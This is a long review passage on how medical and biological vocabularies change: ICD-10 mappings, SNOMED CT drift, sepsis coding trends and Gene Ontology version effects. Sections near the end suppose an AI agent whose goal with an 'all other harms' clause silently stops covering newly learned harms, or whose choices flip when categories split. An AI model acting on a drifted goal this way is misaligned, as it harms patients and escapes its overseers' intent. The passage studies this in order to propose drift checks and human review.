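On October 1, 2015, American doctors and hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM, the US version of the ninth revision of the ICD, to ICD-10-CM. Fung and Richesson (2015) report in *The ICD-10 Transition… Implications for Pragmatic Trials* that the number of codes rose from 14,567 to 69,823, and that two codes for a fracture in an unspecified part of the neck of the femur became 48. The new codes also record the side, the type of fracture, the stage of treatment and how well the bone is healing.

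The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest US public health insurance programs, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published official maps between the two systems, called the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs). CMS's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2015) compares them to a two-way dictionary and warns that "GEMs are not crosswalks". The forward map lists possible new codes for each old one, the backward map lists possible old codes for each new one, and the user has to choose among them.

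Each entry has flags that describe the match. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, a match is exact only if the full meanings are equivalent and the two codes translate only to each other. "Obstruction of bile duct" is an exact match. Another flag marks codes with no acceptable translation, such as the new code for "Type O blood, Rh positive". A third marks codes that need a combination of codes, such as "Severe sepsis with septic shock", which is one code in the new system but takes two in the old one.

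Identical names don't guarantee an exact match. Both systems have "Other specified bacterial diseases", but the old system had a separate code for rhinoscleroma, a chronic infection of the nose, and the new one includes it under "other". A residual category like this changes meaning whenever a related disease gains or loses its own code.

The two systems sometimes classify the same cases by unrelated criteria. For complications of pregnancy, the old codes recorded whether the patient gave birth during that episode of care, whereas many new ones record the trimester. Neither detail determines the other, so the maps link an old code for a complication before birth to all three trimesters. They link the "unspecified" codes only to each other, even though these don't mean the same thing, mainly to keep the list of alternatives from growing too long.

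### How many codes had a clean match

Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues (2018), in *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, classified the old codes that internists had used to bill Illinois Medicaid, the state's public insurance program for people with low incomes.

| Type of match | Share of old codes |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | 34% |
| One old code to several new ones | 26% |
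| Several old codes to one new one | 12% |
| Convoluted | 25% |
| No translation | 2% |

In a convoluted match, the forward and backward maps together link codes in a complex way that fits none of the simpler patterns. These matches made up less than 10% of codes in hematology but more than 60% in obstetrics. An earlier study of Illinois Medicaid by Boyd and colleagues found that they made up 36% of codes across all specialties, according to *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10*.

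*Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification* reports more favorable results. In a hospital database called MIMIC, 10,741 old codes had one new counterpart and 5,297 had several, so about two-thirds were counted as one-to-one. But that count apparently includes codes whose only listed translation is approximate or shared with other old codes. The paper also covers the next change, from ICD-10-CM to ICD-11, where 24,792 codes had one counterpart, 3,453 had several and 927, or about 3%, had none.

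Caskey and colleagues also asked practicing doctors to check 295 translations, chosen because they were convoluted or very common. The doctors found that 43% lost clinical information, created confusing overlaps or changed the meaning. For example, the old code for pain in multiple joints became "Pain in unspecified joint".

Doctors might easily miss other changes, such as how long a heart attack counts as acute, which is eight weeks in ICD-9-CM but four in ICD-10-CM. A rule that calls in everyone with an acute heart attack would include a patient in the sixth week under the old codes but not under the new ones. *Beyond General Equivalency Mappings (GEMs)* points out that the maps treat "old myocardial infarction" as an exact match, even though a heart attack becomes old at different times in the two systems.

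A code can also be ambiguous because it is valid in both the old system and the new one, at least in databases that leave out the decimal point. *Risk of Duplicate ICD Codes for Orthopedic and Injury Related Research* identifies several such codes, although Fung and Richesson told researchers there were none. In those databases, E8841 means an accidental fall from a cliff in the old system and MELAS syndrome, an inherited mitochondrial disease, in the new one. A rule that uses the code without checking the record's date could apply the wrong meaning.

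### Translating a rule is different from translating a record

The old code "Injury to renal artery" doesn't specify the side or the type of injury. The forward map translates it as "Unspecified injury of unspecified renal artery", which is right for an old record, because a translator shouldn't invent details. But a rule about renal artery injuries should now also cover "Laceration of right renal artery" and many other specific codes. To find them, someone has to search the backward map for every new code that translates to the old one.

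According to Fung and Richesson, the forward map covers 92.0% of the old codes but leads to only 23.8% of the new ones, while the backward map covers 99.0% of the new codes. A rule translated with the forward map alone would therefore miss most of the detailed codes that doctors were supposed to start using.

*Preparing for the ICD-10-CM Transition* (Fung, Richesson and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 32 lists of codes from clinical trials. Using both maps gave better precision and recall than the forward map alone, with an average F score of 0.67. Methods that also followed indirect connections between codes found more of the right codes but also more wrong ones. Their F scores, 0.62 and 0.60, were not significantly different from 0.67. All the methods did worse on loosely defined conditions such as chronic pain, and all needed a human check. The scores are lower than those of Elkheder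 and colleagues, but they are calculated over codes rather than patients, so a rarely used code matters as much as a common one.

With enough human work, a translated rule can identify patients very accurately. Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, translated nine disease definitions from the ICD to SNOMED CT and applied them to a hospital database of over five million patients. When the researchers built the new concept lists by hand, the wrongly included and wrongly missed patients together came to at most 0.26% of the true cases. Automatic translation had error rates of up to 10%, except for one rheumatoid arthritis list that reached 250%. That method had included everything below each translated concept, whether or not the original authors wanted it.

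The errors that remained in the handmade lists came mostly from merges. The original definition of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder included the ICD-9-CM code 314.0 and excluded 314.00, a more specific code below it. Both translate to the same SNOMED CT concept. Once the records contain only that concept, no query can include the patients coded 314.0 and leave out those coded 314.00.

Other parts of a record can sometimes supply the missing information. HHS (2013) describes how the government converted hospital records to estimate the effect of the new codes on payments. Its software used everything on the record to choose among the alternatives, rather than translating the codes one by one. Insurers often wanted a single translation for each code, so CMS produced separate one-to-one maps for payment. Find-A-Code's *ICD-10-CM GEMs & RMs* notes that the GEMs had their final update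 in 2018, so they can't cover codes added since then.

### How loose a translation can be

Covering more of the old codes usually means accepting a rougher match. *Lost in transformation* compared several ways of translating 585 ICD codes related to kidney disease. Phecodes, which are broad groups of billing codes for research, covered 95% of them, but one group combined 51 codes. SNOMED CT covered only 35%, but most of its matches were one-to-one. Phecodes may work for estimating how common a kidney problem is but be useless for choosing a patient's treatment. SNOMED International's *General Quality Assurance Principles for Maps* warns that a map fit for analytics may not suit clinical decision support.

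The acceptable amount of error depends on what happens next. Suppose an old record belongs under a rule with probability *p*. Acting on it gains *b* if it does belong and costs *c* if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

In an invented example, inviting someone for a liver check gains 10 points if they need it and loses 1 point if they don't. The threshold is then about 0.09, so the clinic should invite people even on a weak match. If an irreversible operation gains 10 points for the right patient and loses 200 for the wrong one, the threshold is about 0.95. HISTORY-MAX therefore suits the invitation, and HISTORY-MIN suits the operation, probably with a fresh diagnosis as well.

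By the same reasoning, an agent should use the strict setting when its goal triggers an action that nobody can undo. This is an inference, since SNOMED International designed the settings for searching records. It also applies only to conditions that permit an action, and those that forbid one need the loose setting. For example, a program might be allowed to prescribe penicillin to anyone without an allergy to it. If a patient's old allergy code has only a "possibly equivalent to" link, a search using HISTORY-MIN will miss the code, and the patient could die. SNOMED International suggests HISTORY-MIN for clinical decision support, but that would be dangerous here.

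Medical researchers already make this distinction. Hripcsak and colleagues translated two definitions of heart failure, one for including patients in a study and one for excluding them. For exclusion, they used three general concepts and everything below them. For inclusion, where false positives were the greater worry, they used 29 more specific concepts and left out the concepts below some of them.

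An agent with a goal about non-A, non-B hepatitis would need both settings at once. It shouldn't give anyone hepatitis C drugs on the basis of the old diagnosis alone. But if it also screens blood donors, it should turn away everyone with the old diagnosis until a test shows their blood is safe.

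## How does a concept's meaning change without anyone deciding to change it?

A concept drifts when its content or use changes but its identifier stays the same, so people who rely on it get no warning from a historical link. This happens in three main ways: a residual concept loses cases when a neighboring concept appears, an edit elsewhere in the hierarchy changes what a concept implies, or doctors start applying an unchanged concept to different patients.

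### Residual concepts

A catch-all concept, often labeled "not elsewhere classified", covers whatever a vocabulary's other concepts leave out. People can define it only by exclusion, so its meaning depends on which other concepts the vocabulary contains. Cimino warned that this meaning would change subtly as the vocabulary grew, which he called "semantic drift", and that people would then misread old records. He therefore wanted vocabularies to reject catch-all concepts.

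Suppose a hospital treats the same mix of 1,000 pneumonia patients every year (all the numbers are invented). Pneumococcus causes 550 of the cases and influenza causes 200. *Mycoplasma*, which is usually mild, causes 100, and *Legionella*, which is often severe, causes 50. The remaining 100 patients have something else. The first release of the hospital's vocabulary names only the two most common causes, and each later release adds one more.

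| Release | Causes with their own concept | Patients under "other pneumonia" | Deaths among them | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumococcus, influenza | 250 | 12 | 4.8% |
| 2 | Also *Mycoplasma* | 150 | 11 | 7.3% |
| 3 | Also *Legionella* | 100 | 6 | 6.0% |

By the third release, "other pneumonia" has lost 60% of its patients. Its death rate has risen by half and then partly fallen back, although nobody's illness or treatment has changed. If *P* is the set of all pneumonia patients and *S*₁ to *S*ₖ are the types with their own concepts, the residual concept covers

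*P* \ (*S*₁ ∪ … ∪ *S*ₖ),

and every new *S* removes patients from it. No editor has touched the concept itself, so an editor who checks it against the rule of permanence would find the same identifier, label and parent as before.

Cimino's objection doesn't apply to "not otherwise specified", which only means the doctor gave no further detail. Doctors may use plain "pneumonia" less often once they have more specific terms, but *Legionella* pneumonia is still pneumonia, so the old records stay true.

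If the hospital filed the 250 patients under plain "pneumonia", it would lose what their doctors had ruled out. SNOMED CT's links from residual concepts to their parents lose the same kind of information. The hospital could instead write the exclusions into the concept. "Pneumonia not due to pneumococcus or influenza" means the same thing however many types editors add later. But a concept with fifty exclusions would be clumsy, and from the third release on, this one would overlap with the *Legionella* concept. The overlap is a problem for a system like the ICD, which needs to count each case exactly once.

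A residual concept in the World Health Organization's drug classification, known as ATC, changed more abruptly. In 2016 the code C07FB02 meant "metoprolol and other antihypertensives", which covered combinations of metoprolol, a common blood-pressure drug, with various others. In 2017 the editors added a separate code for metoprolol with amlodipine and relabeled C07FB02 "metoprolol and felodipine". Unni, Touré and colleagues, in *SPHN strategy to unravel the semantic drift between versions of standard terminologies*, point out that a researcher who now uses this code to study felodipine will also get older records of patients who took other combinations. Unlike the label "Other pneumonia", this label changed, so a program can detect the change.

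### Edits elsewhere in the hierarchy

Software can infer that a patient with acne has a skin disorder only if "acne" is somewhere below "disorder of skin" in the hierarchy. SNOMED CT once placed it there, but Ceusters and Mullin found that by July 2018 it no longer did. A search for skin disorders and everything below them would have missed the acne patients. "Bacterial sepsis" had similarly lost its links to bloodstream infection.

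*Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* describes the same problem in a large international network for research on patient data. Members reported that lists of concepts differed depending on which version of the SNOMED CT hierarchy they had used. Different versions also assigned the same code to different kinds of data, which moved it to a different database table that an existing query might not search. The network noticed the problem only after many more groups had started running studies on its data.

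Some general concepts never had a firm meaning. According to SNOMED International's *2025 Early Visibility Release Notifications* (2025), editors withdrew the concept "Complication" in 2022 because nobody had consistently defined what belonged under it. Until then, a search for complications returned whatever editors had happened to file there. SNOMED International also announced plans to retire 371 concepts that mention a complication without specifying its nature.

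Whether an edit to the hierarchy changes a concept's meaning depends on what fixes the meaning. SNOMED International's *11.4 versioning* repeats the rule that the concept's full name does. Under that rule, "acne" meant the same thing throughout, and the editors just made a mistake about where it belonged. That is reasonable for a doctor, who reads the name and knows what acne is. But for a program that gets all its information about acne from the hierarchy, the concept has changed for practical purposes.

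### The same concept for different patients

Sepsis is a well-documented example of a term whose use changed. American hospitals had codes for severe sepsis and septic shock throughout 2009–2014, and the number of patients given these codes rose quickly. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) used data from 7.8 million adult hospital stays to test whether sepsis itself had become more common.

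They applied one clinical definition to every year. A patient counted if doctors had taken a blood culture, given at least four days of antibiotics and recorded a sign of organ failure, such as starting a ventilator, within two days of the culture. (Patients who died or moved to a hospice or another hospital could count with fewer days of antibiotics.) By this definition sepsis rose by 0.6% a year, or about 3% over five years, and the annual rise was statistically indistinguishable from no change. By the codes it rose by 10.3% a year, or about 63% over five years.

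The codes also made treatment look more successful. Deaths in hospital fell by 7.0% a year among patients with the codes, but by 3.3% among those who met the clinical definition. When the researchers counted discharges to a hospice along with deaths, the decline under the clinical definition was 1.3% a year and no longer statistically significant. Hospitals had probably begun to use the codes for milder cases, which would lower the death rate among coded patients even if no patient's chances improved.

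*Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* describes two likely causes. Doctors and hospital coders had become more aware of sepsis, and hospitals had financial incentives to record more severe illness. Many of the additional codes may well have been correct. When physicians reviewed 510 patients' records for Rhee and colleagues, they estimated that the codes caught only 32% of sepsis cases, compared with 70% for the clinical definition. So doctors may have been using the codes more in line with their official meaning. Even so, anyone who used the codes to track sepsis would have wrongly concluded that it had become much more common.

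A clinical definition can also drift. Rhee and colleagues left the blood test for lactate out of their trend analysis because hospitals were ordering it more often every year, which could have raised the number of sepsis cases found even if no more patients had sepsis. They kept blood cultures, which could cause the same problem if doctors started ordering more of them.

In Hong Kong, the codes were wrong in the opposite direction. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* reports that sepsis measured from clinical data rose by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018, from 623 to 756 cases per 100,000 people, while cases with an explicit sepsis code fell by 4.0% a year. An analyst therefore can't correct for drift by assuming that doctors always apply a diagnosis more freely over time.

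Old labels that doctors still use can cause similar errors. In *Hospital-wide natural language processing summarising the health data of 1 million patients*, Bean, Kraljevic and colleagues (2023) used software to assign SNOMED CT concepts to the notes of a London hospital trust. Type 1 diabetes first appeared in patients' notes at an average age of 55 for men and 53 for women, although the disease usually begins much earlier. These ages are high partly because the study left out children and counted first mentions rather than diagnoses. But the researchers think another cause was "IDDM", an outdated abbreviation for insulin-dependent diabetes. The software recorded it as type 1, but doctors had probably also used it for older people with type 2 who were starting insulin. The researchers suggest having the software treat the abbreviation as ambiguous.

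### An audit of 34 releases

Ceusters and Mullin tried to measure how stable the meanings of concepts in SNOMED CT are. They distinguish a concept's label, its formal position (taken to be all the concepts above it, at every level) and its instances (the records people have tagged with it). They had no records tagged under different releases, so they could study only changes in labels and positions.

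Their audit covered 403,360 concepts in 34 releases, from January 2002 to July 2018. They computed a string of 34 characters, one per release, for every concept, every full name and every link between a concept and one of its ancestors. A "1" means that the item was present, a hyphen that editors had not yet introduced it, and a "0" that they had withdrawn it. For links, an exclamation mark means that the link ended because editors retired the ancestor itself. For example, the name "Accidental prilocaine poisoning (disorder)" has the string

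`1111100011111111111111111111111111`

because editors withdrew it after five releases and restored it three releases later. In between, the same concept was called "Accidental prilocaine poisoning (event)", which has the string

`-----11100000000000000000000000000`

Only 61,001 concepts, or 15%, had exactly the same ancestors in every release in which they were active. This is a poor estimate of how many concepts kept their meaning. "Clinical finding", a very general category, became an ancestor of "Bacterial sepsis" only in the fifth release. The same reorganization probably affected a great many older disorders, and few doctors would say it changed what any of them meant. On the other hand, the 15% may include many of the 9,689 concepts that lasted for only one release and had no time to change.

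Ancestors that seem to have disappeared by accident are more worrying. The researchers looked for two signs of this. In 7,583 concepts, an ancestor vanished and later came back. In others, a group of ancestors was missing after editors retired a different ancestor, as with "Bacterial sepsis". The paper reports 39,771 active concepts with this second sign, but that figure seems to come from subtracting a count for all concepts from a count for active ones. The numbers in its table imply 102,492, or 30% of active concepts.

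The researchers then inspected 100 concepts with each sign. They judged that 83 of those with a gap and 91 of the other 100 lacked at least one ancestor they should have had. Both samples contained only concepts active since the first release, so the rates could differ for newer ones.

About 32,000 concepts had their full names reworded, not counting changes to the tag in parentheses. Many changes were harmless, such as "Parainfluenza virus II antibody" becoming "Human parainfluenza virus 2 antibody". But editors had given a reason for only 19% of all name changes, including changes to the tags. A program with 99 substitution rules, such as one treating "HLA" and "human leukocyte antigen" as the same, filtered out some of the rest but still left over 48,000 changes for people to check.

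In a random sample of 200 concepts with such a change, 15 had clearly shifted in meaning, so the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 12%. One of the 15 changed from "Number of previous abortions" to "Number of previous induced termination of pregnancy". Doctors have traditionally used "abortion" for miscarriages too, so a woman who had two miscarriages may now be recorded as having chosen to end two pregnancies.

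Another concept's name changed from "Product containing miglitol" to "Product containing only miglitol", and then to "Product containing precisely miglitol". Miglitol is a diabetes drug, and each name also included the dose. A tablet that combined miglitol with another drug would fit the first name but not the second. Editors made over 300 series of changes like this in 2018. Ceusters and Mullin argue that retiring the old concepts would have been more consistent with permanence.

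These 15 cases are better evidence against permanence than the 85% of concepts whose ancestors changed, because they involve the full name and not just the concept's position in the hierarchy.

The audit had no patient data, so it could not detect a change like the one in sepsis. If doctors start using a concept for milder cases, its label and ancestors stay the same. The method would also miss the change in "other pneumonia", because *Legionella* pneumonia is a sibling of that concept, not an ancestor. Every string for "other pneumonia" would be all 1s even as the concept lost most of its patients.

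### Audits that compare labels

Researchers who look for errors in SNOMED CT have paid little attention to drift. Lee and colleagues collected 251 terms for types of error from 70 studies, and only one, "concept drift", concerned outdated content. The low count is partly due to their choice of keywords, since a separate search for "outdated" found more studies.

Unni and colleagues audited three classifications used in Swiss hospitals, namely ATC, a national list of operations and the German version of the ICD. They scored how similar each code's label was to its label in the previous version. Between 2016 and 2017, the labels of seven ATC codes changed. One went from "gemtuzumab" to "gemtuzumab ozogamicin", a fuller name for the same drug. Another went from "combinations" to "potassium (different salts in combination)", and the researchers couldn't tell whether the code's meaning had changed.

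One system for tracking versions of medical codes treats any change of label as a possible change of meaning, even though this causes many false alarms. It adds the year to each code, so the 2016 and 2017 versions of C07FB02 have separate identifiers, and it marks the two versions as equivalent only if their labels match. Automatic checks then warn a hospital if its data contain a code that later changed or disappeared. However, hospitals often don't record which version they used and have to infer it from the date.

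This approach wrongly treats identical labels as proof of identical meaning. Unni and colleagues write that data whose label has never changed can be interpreted "without any confusion", but that isn't true of a residual code. If "other pneumonia" kept its label for ten years, their system would mark all ten versions as equivalent. They note that the meaning of a code on the operations list can depend on which other codes exist, but their program doesn't check for this.

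SNOMED CT's editors have continued to rename some concepts and retire others. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2022 International Edition* (2022) announced that "secondary" would become "metastatic" in the names of cancers that had spread, with the old wording kept as a synonym. This renaming seems harmless. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2025 International Edition* (2025) reported that the editors had retired and replaced disorders and procedures that mentioned an "arm" or "leg" without qualification, since people could misread which part of the limb was meant.

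It can be hard to predict which approach editors will choose. A user complained about this on a SNOMED International web page and listed several concepts that editors had only renamed. One of them, "Fort Bragg fever", became "Fever due to *Leptospira autumnalis*". If a doctor had diagnosed Fort Bragg fever from the symptoms alone, the record now names a bacterium that perhaps nobody tested for. This is uncomfortably close to renaming "non-A, non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C".

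### A goal with a residual clause

Like curators, people who write goals have reason to use a catch-all, because they can't list everything that matters. Suppose an agent manages a hospital's drug supply and has the goal of avoiding "overdoses, allergic reactions and all other harms". Its world model later gains a category for antibiotic resistance, which the agent had been making worse by overusing antibiotics. None of the curators' papers discusses such an agent, so what follows is an inference.

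If "other" means harms for which the world model has no category, the clause stops covering antibiotic resistance as soon as the agent learns about it, just as "other pneumonia" stopped covering *Legionella*. The agent then understands the harm but has no reason to avoid it unless someone adds it to the goal.

If "other" means every harm in the world model except overdoses and allergic reactions, the clause covers the new category. This is probably closer to what the authors wanted. But a mistaken classification, as with hepatitis G, would make the agent avoid something harmless.

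Medical researchers face a similar choice when they write search rules, which can either list the subtypes to include or take all subtypes except a few. When a new subtype is added, the first kind of rule misses it and the second includes it, even if the researchers would have excluded it. *SNOMED CT Concept Hierarchies for Computable Clinical Phenotypes* leaves open which kind stays accurate longer.

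A residual clause can also change in meaning when the model merely becomes more detailed. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each category of "other harm" that a drug causes. Drug A damages the kidneys and drug B causes a rash, so the agent loses 1 point for choosing either. If the model then divides kidney damage into three categories, and drug A causes all three, the agent loses 3 points for choosing drug A and switches to drug B. The switch may be sensible, since kidney damage is usually worse than a rash. But if the model had instead divided rashes into three categories, and drug B caused all three, the agent would have chosen the drug that damages the kidneys. Scoring each harm by how much worse off it leaves the patient would avoid this, provided the agent has a measure of "worse off" that doesn't depend on its list of categories.

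Removing the residual clause would not make the goal safe from drift. An agent with the goal of reducing sepsis, as measured by diagnosis codes, could have kept the same identifiers in its goal and still misjudged its progress. In the United States, it would have concluded that it was failing badly when the true rate was roughly steady. In Hong Kong, it would have seen coded cases fall by about 31% in nine years while sepsis was becoming more common.

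### Checks for drift

Different kinds of drift call for different checks.

| What happens | Label | Ancestors | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A residual concept gains a sibling | Same | Same | Raise an alert for every new sibling |
| Editors change the hierarchy above a concept | Same | Different | Compare ancestors between releases |
| Editors reword a label | Different | Often the same | Compare labels, then ask a person |
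| Doctors apply a concept to different patients | Same | Same | Compare the records with fixed criteria |

*SNOMED CT Concept Hierarchies for Computable Clinical Phenotypes* recommends automatic alerts for new concepts within the range of a search rule. The same alerts would work for residual concepts, and a program could easily produce them from just the old and new lists of siblings.

A change in use is harder to detect because the ontology contains no trace of it. For each year, Rhee and colleagues calculated the sepsis code's recall, which is the share of hospital stays meeting their fixed clinical criteria that also had the code. If recall rises from 30% to 45%, doctors are applying the code to cases they would previously have left out. The code's precision shows whether they are also applying it to patients who don't have the disease. Both measures are stable only if the criteria are,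 as the lactate test showed.

An agent could also keep a set of old cases with its goal and classify them again after every update to its world model. The cases don't change, so any difference in the results must come from the agent. This would catch an agent that had begun to classify mild infections as sepsis. It would not show how the agent handles kinds of cases that nobody had seen when the set was made, which is where a residual clause matters most.

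People still have to judge whether a flagged change matters. That is hard for a vocabulary with hundreds of thousands of concepts, but a goal might mention only a dozen. The people who wrote it could review every change to those concepts, their ancestors and their siblings before letting the agent act on the new version.

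## How much do conclusions change when the ontology changes?

A concept can drift without changing conclusions if the affected records don't matter to the question. To find out how often conclusions do change, researchers have reanalyzed old data with different releases of an ontology. Most of these studies test enrichment analysis, one use of the Gene Ontology.

### How enrichment analysis works

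Enrichment analysis looks for concepts that turn up in a list of genes, such as those that become more active during an infection, more often than chance would predict. Hale, Thapa and Ghersi (2019), in *FunSet*, give the usual formula. If *K* of an organism's *N* genes have records under a concept, the probability that a random list of *n* genes includes at least *k* of them is

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(*K*, *x*) · C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *x*) / C(*N*, *n*),

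where *x* runs from *k* up to *K* or *n*, whichever is smaller, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If the probability is low, usually below 0.05, the biologist calls the concept significant. Real programs test thousands of concepts at once and apply a stricter threshold to compensate.

In an invented example, an organism has 20 genes and an experiment picks out 5 of them. Six of the 20 have records under "gene regulation", and 4 of those 6 are among the 5 picked out, compared with an average of 1.5 expected by chance. The probability of getting at least 4 by chance is 0.014, so the biologist concludes that the experiment affected gene regulation.

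But three of the six genes count only because their records are under "DNA-binding switch", a narrower concept below "gene regulation" in the hierarchy. Two of those three are on the list. If editors move the narrower concept to another parent, the conclusion disappears, even though the list and the records haven't changed. If someone then discovers that the one remaining gene on the list regulates other genes too, a single new record restores the conclusion.

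| Situation | Genes under "gene regulation" | Of these, on the list | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ontology | 6 | 4 | 0.014 |
| Editors move the narrower concept | 3 | 2 | 0.140 |
| A curator then adds one record | 4 | 3 | 0.032 |

Kirsten, Gross and colleagues (2011) describe a real case of the first change in *GOMMA*. They analyzed the same gene list with the September 2009 and March 2011 releases of the Gene Ontology, using the same records both times. Between the releases, editors had moved the concept for transcription factors that bind DNA away from its parent, "transcription regulator activity". The parent dropped from about 1,150 records to about 440 and was no longer significant.

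Two other concepts were significant in both releases, and three were significant only in the later one. Two of those three, "water binding" and "ice binding", are in parts of the ontology that editors had not changed. The researchers suggest that edits elsewhere had reduced the total number of genes in the comparison. If so, edits to unrelated concepts can change a conclusion.

### Results from two gene lists and from thousands

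Groß, Hartung and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of ontology evolution on functional analyses*, found results "surprisingly stable". They compared results from 2007 and 2010 for two lists of genes that natural selection seems to have favored, one for primates and one for rodents. The primate list kept most of its 19 significant concepts, while the number for the rodent list fell from 23 to 8. Agreement between the two years, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81 for primates and 0.52 for rodents.

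The researchers then grouped significant concepts that were directly connected in the hierarchy, and counted a group as stable if it shared at least one concept with a group from the other year. Agreement between the two years rose to 1 for primates and 0.875 for rodents. This rule is very lenient. One rodent group, about responses to stimuli, still counted as stable after losing 13 of its 19 concepts. Grouping also helped less in 50 simulated datasets, where average agreement was about 0.7.

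Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They took gene lists from 104 analyses of 92 diseases, based on more than 23,000 human samples, and analyzed each list with yearly releases of the ontology from 2004 to 2015. Early and recent results agreed poorly. For influenza, four concepts were significant in 2004, none of them about immunity, and 112 were significant in 2015. For pancreatic cancer, the number rose from zero to 81.

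In the largest study, *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology and their impact on genomic data*, Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018) took 2,573 published gene lists and compared the results a biologist would have obtained around the time of publication with those from January 2018. Since nobody knows what level of agreement is good, they also compared the old results for one list with the new results for an unrelated list, 1,000 times. They called a list's results stable if the old and new versions agreed more closely than 95% of these unrelated pairs did. By this standard, results were stable for 53% of all the lists, 71% of those up to ten years old and 38% of those 12 to 16 years old.

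Nearly half the lists failed this test, even though it is easy to pass. A result counts as stable if it still resembles itself more than it resembles some other experiment, and the researchers note that an overlap of about 1% could be enough.

In a more recent study, *Exploring the Evolution of the Gene Ontology and its Impact*, Chen, Takes and colleagues looked at a field where knowledge was changing fast. A widely cited 2020 paper had identified human proteins that interact with the proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19, using 2017 data for its enrichment analysis. Chen, Takes and colleagues redid that analysis for 17 groups of proteins and compared the 20 most significant concepts in each. They report that in the median group, 15 of the 20 concepts were the same in 2017 and March 2020, but only 11 were the same in 2017 and September 2023.

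### Why the studies seem to disagree

Researchers' answers differ in large part because they measure agreement differently. Hale and colleagues tested their software on a list of genes that probably drive cancer. Between 2013 and 2018 the list gained 364 significant concepts and lost 64, bringing the total to 630. That means 330 were significant in 2013 and 266 in both years. Those 266 are 81% of the 2013 concepts but only 42% of the 2018 concepts.

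| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of old results that survive | 266 / 330 | 81% |
| Dice index: twice the shared results, divided by the sum of both totals | 532 / 960 | 55% |
| Share of new results that the old release already found | 266 / 630 | 42% |
| Jaccard index: shared results divided by all results from either year | 266 / 694 | 38% |

Groß and colleagues used the Dice index, which is never lower than the Jaccard index that the later studies used. Their 0.52 for rodents would be 0.35 on the Jaccard scale.

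The Jaccard index also counts new discoveries as disagreement. In Jacobson and colleagues' data, the average list went from 21 significant concepts to 110. A list that kept all 21 and gained 89 would score only 0.19. For influenza, which had four significant concepts in 2004 and 112 in 2015, the highest possible score is 0.036.

Hale and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Wadi and colleagues, in which outdated tools recovered only 26% of the processes and pathways that current data identified. Like the third row of the table, this figure measures how much users of old tools miss, not how much of what they find is wrong.

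The time span matters too. Groß and colleagues' main comparison covered three years, while Tomczak and colleagues' covered up to eleven. Tomczak and colleagues also saw only small changes from year to year, but these added up over a decade.

Finally, most of the studies count only exact matches, so they may overstate how much conclusions change. In *A task-based approach for Gene Ontology evaluation*, Clarke, Loguercio and colleagues (2013) compared the ten most significant concepts for a type of brain tumor in 2006 and 2012 and found no overlap. But the 2006 list included "transmission of nerve impulse" and the 2012 list included "regulation of transmission of nerve impulse", and both lists included concepts about cell division. A biologist would probably have drawn similar conclusions from either.

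The viral protein Nsp9 is a harder case. Its 2017 and 2023 results had only one concept in common, and they moved from RNA transport to subjects that included nuclear transport and the location of RNA. Chen and colleagues think this would have changed how biologists interpreted the protein's role, but someone who only wanted to know whether it interferes with the movement of RNA might not have noticed a difference.

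A strict significance threshold also exaggerates changes. In Groß and colleagues' simulations, most concepts that gained or lost significance had changed in probability by less than 0.1. Tomczak and colleagues found that individual concepts for two cancers moved back and forth across the threshold from year to year.

*A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that older studies are generally more optimistic about stability than recent ones. Most of the evidence comes from years when the Gene Ontology was growing. Chen and colleagues found that the number of concepts peaked in December 2018 and then declined, so future comparisons may show more lost conclusions and fewer new ones.

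### New evidence or revised concepts

Pitarch and colleagues also complain that these evaluations often don't separate the effect of the ontology from that of the records. Three of the studies separated them by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

Clarke and colleagues chose glioblastoma, a brain tumor unusually rich in blood vessels, because a good analysis should find the concept "angiogenesis", the formation of blood vessels. The probability for this concept fell from 0.024 with the 2007 release to about 0.00000001 with the 2012 release. The researchers saw much the same trends when they changed only the records, but the results hardly changed when they updated only the ontology. They stress that this holds for one dataset.

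Tomczak and colleagues also found, for many more diseases, that changing the records affected results more than changing the ontology. With the 2004 ontology and recent records, the median agreement with the 2015 results was 0.27. With a recent ontology and old records, it was between 0.038 and 0.1 for every year up to 2010. In the study by Groß and colleagues, the records mattered more for the rodent list and the ontology mattered more for the primate list. For rodents, changing only the records reduced agreement to 0.5, and changing only the ontology reduced it to 0.84. For primates, the figures were 0.97 and 0.70. Records therefore probably matter more in general, but there are many exceptions.

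In the influenza example, a new concept made no difference to the conclusion for four years because curators had filed so little under it. Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing interferon-gamma, a signaling protein. Editors added the concept "response to interferon-gamma" in March 2008, but until 2011 only 15 genes had records under it, and only two of those were among the 967 genes on the influenza list. In 2012 the number of genes with records under it rose to 87, and the concept became significant. Tomczak and colleagues attribute the increase to research that followed the 2009 influenza pandemic.

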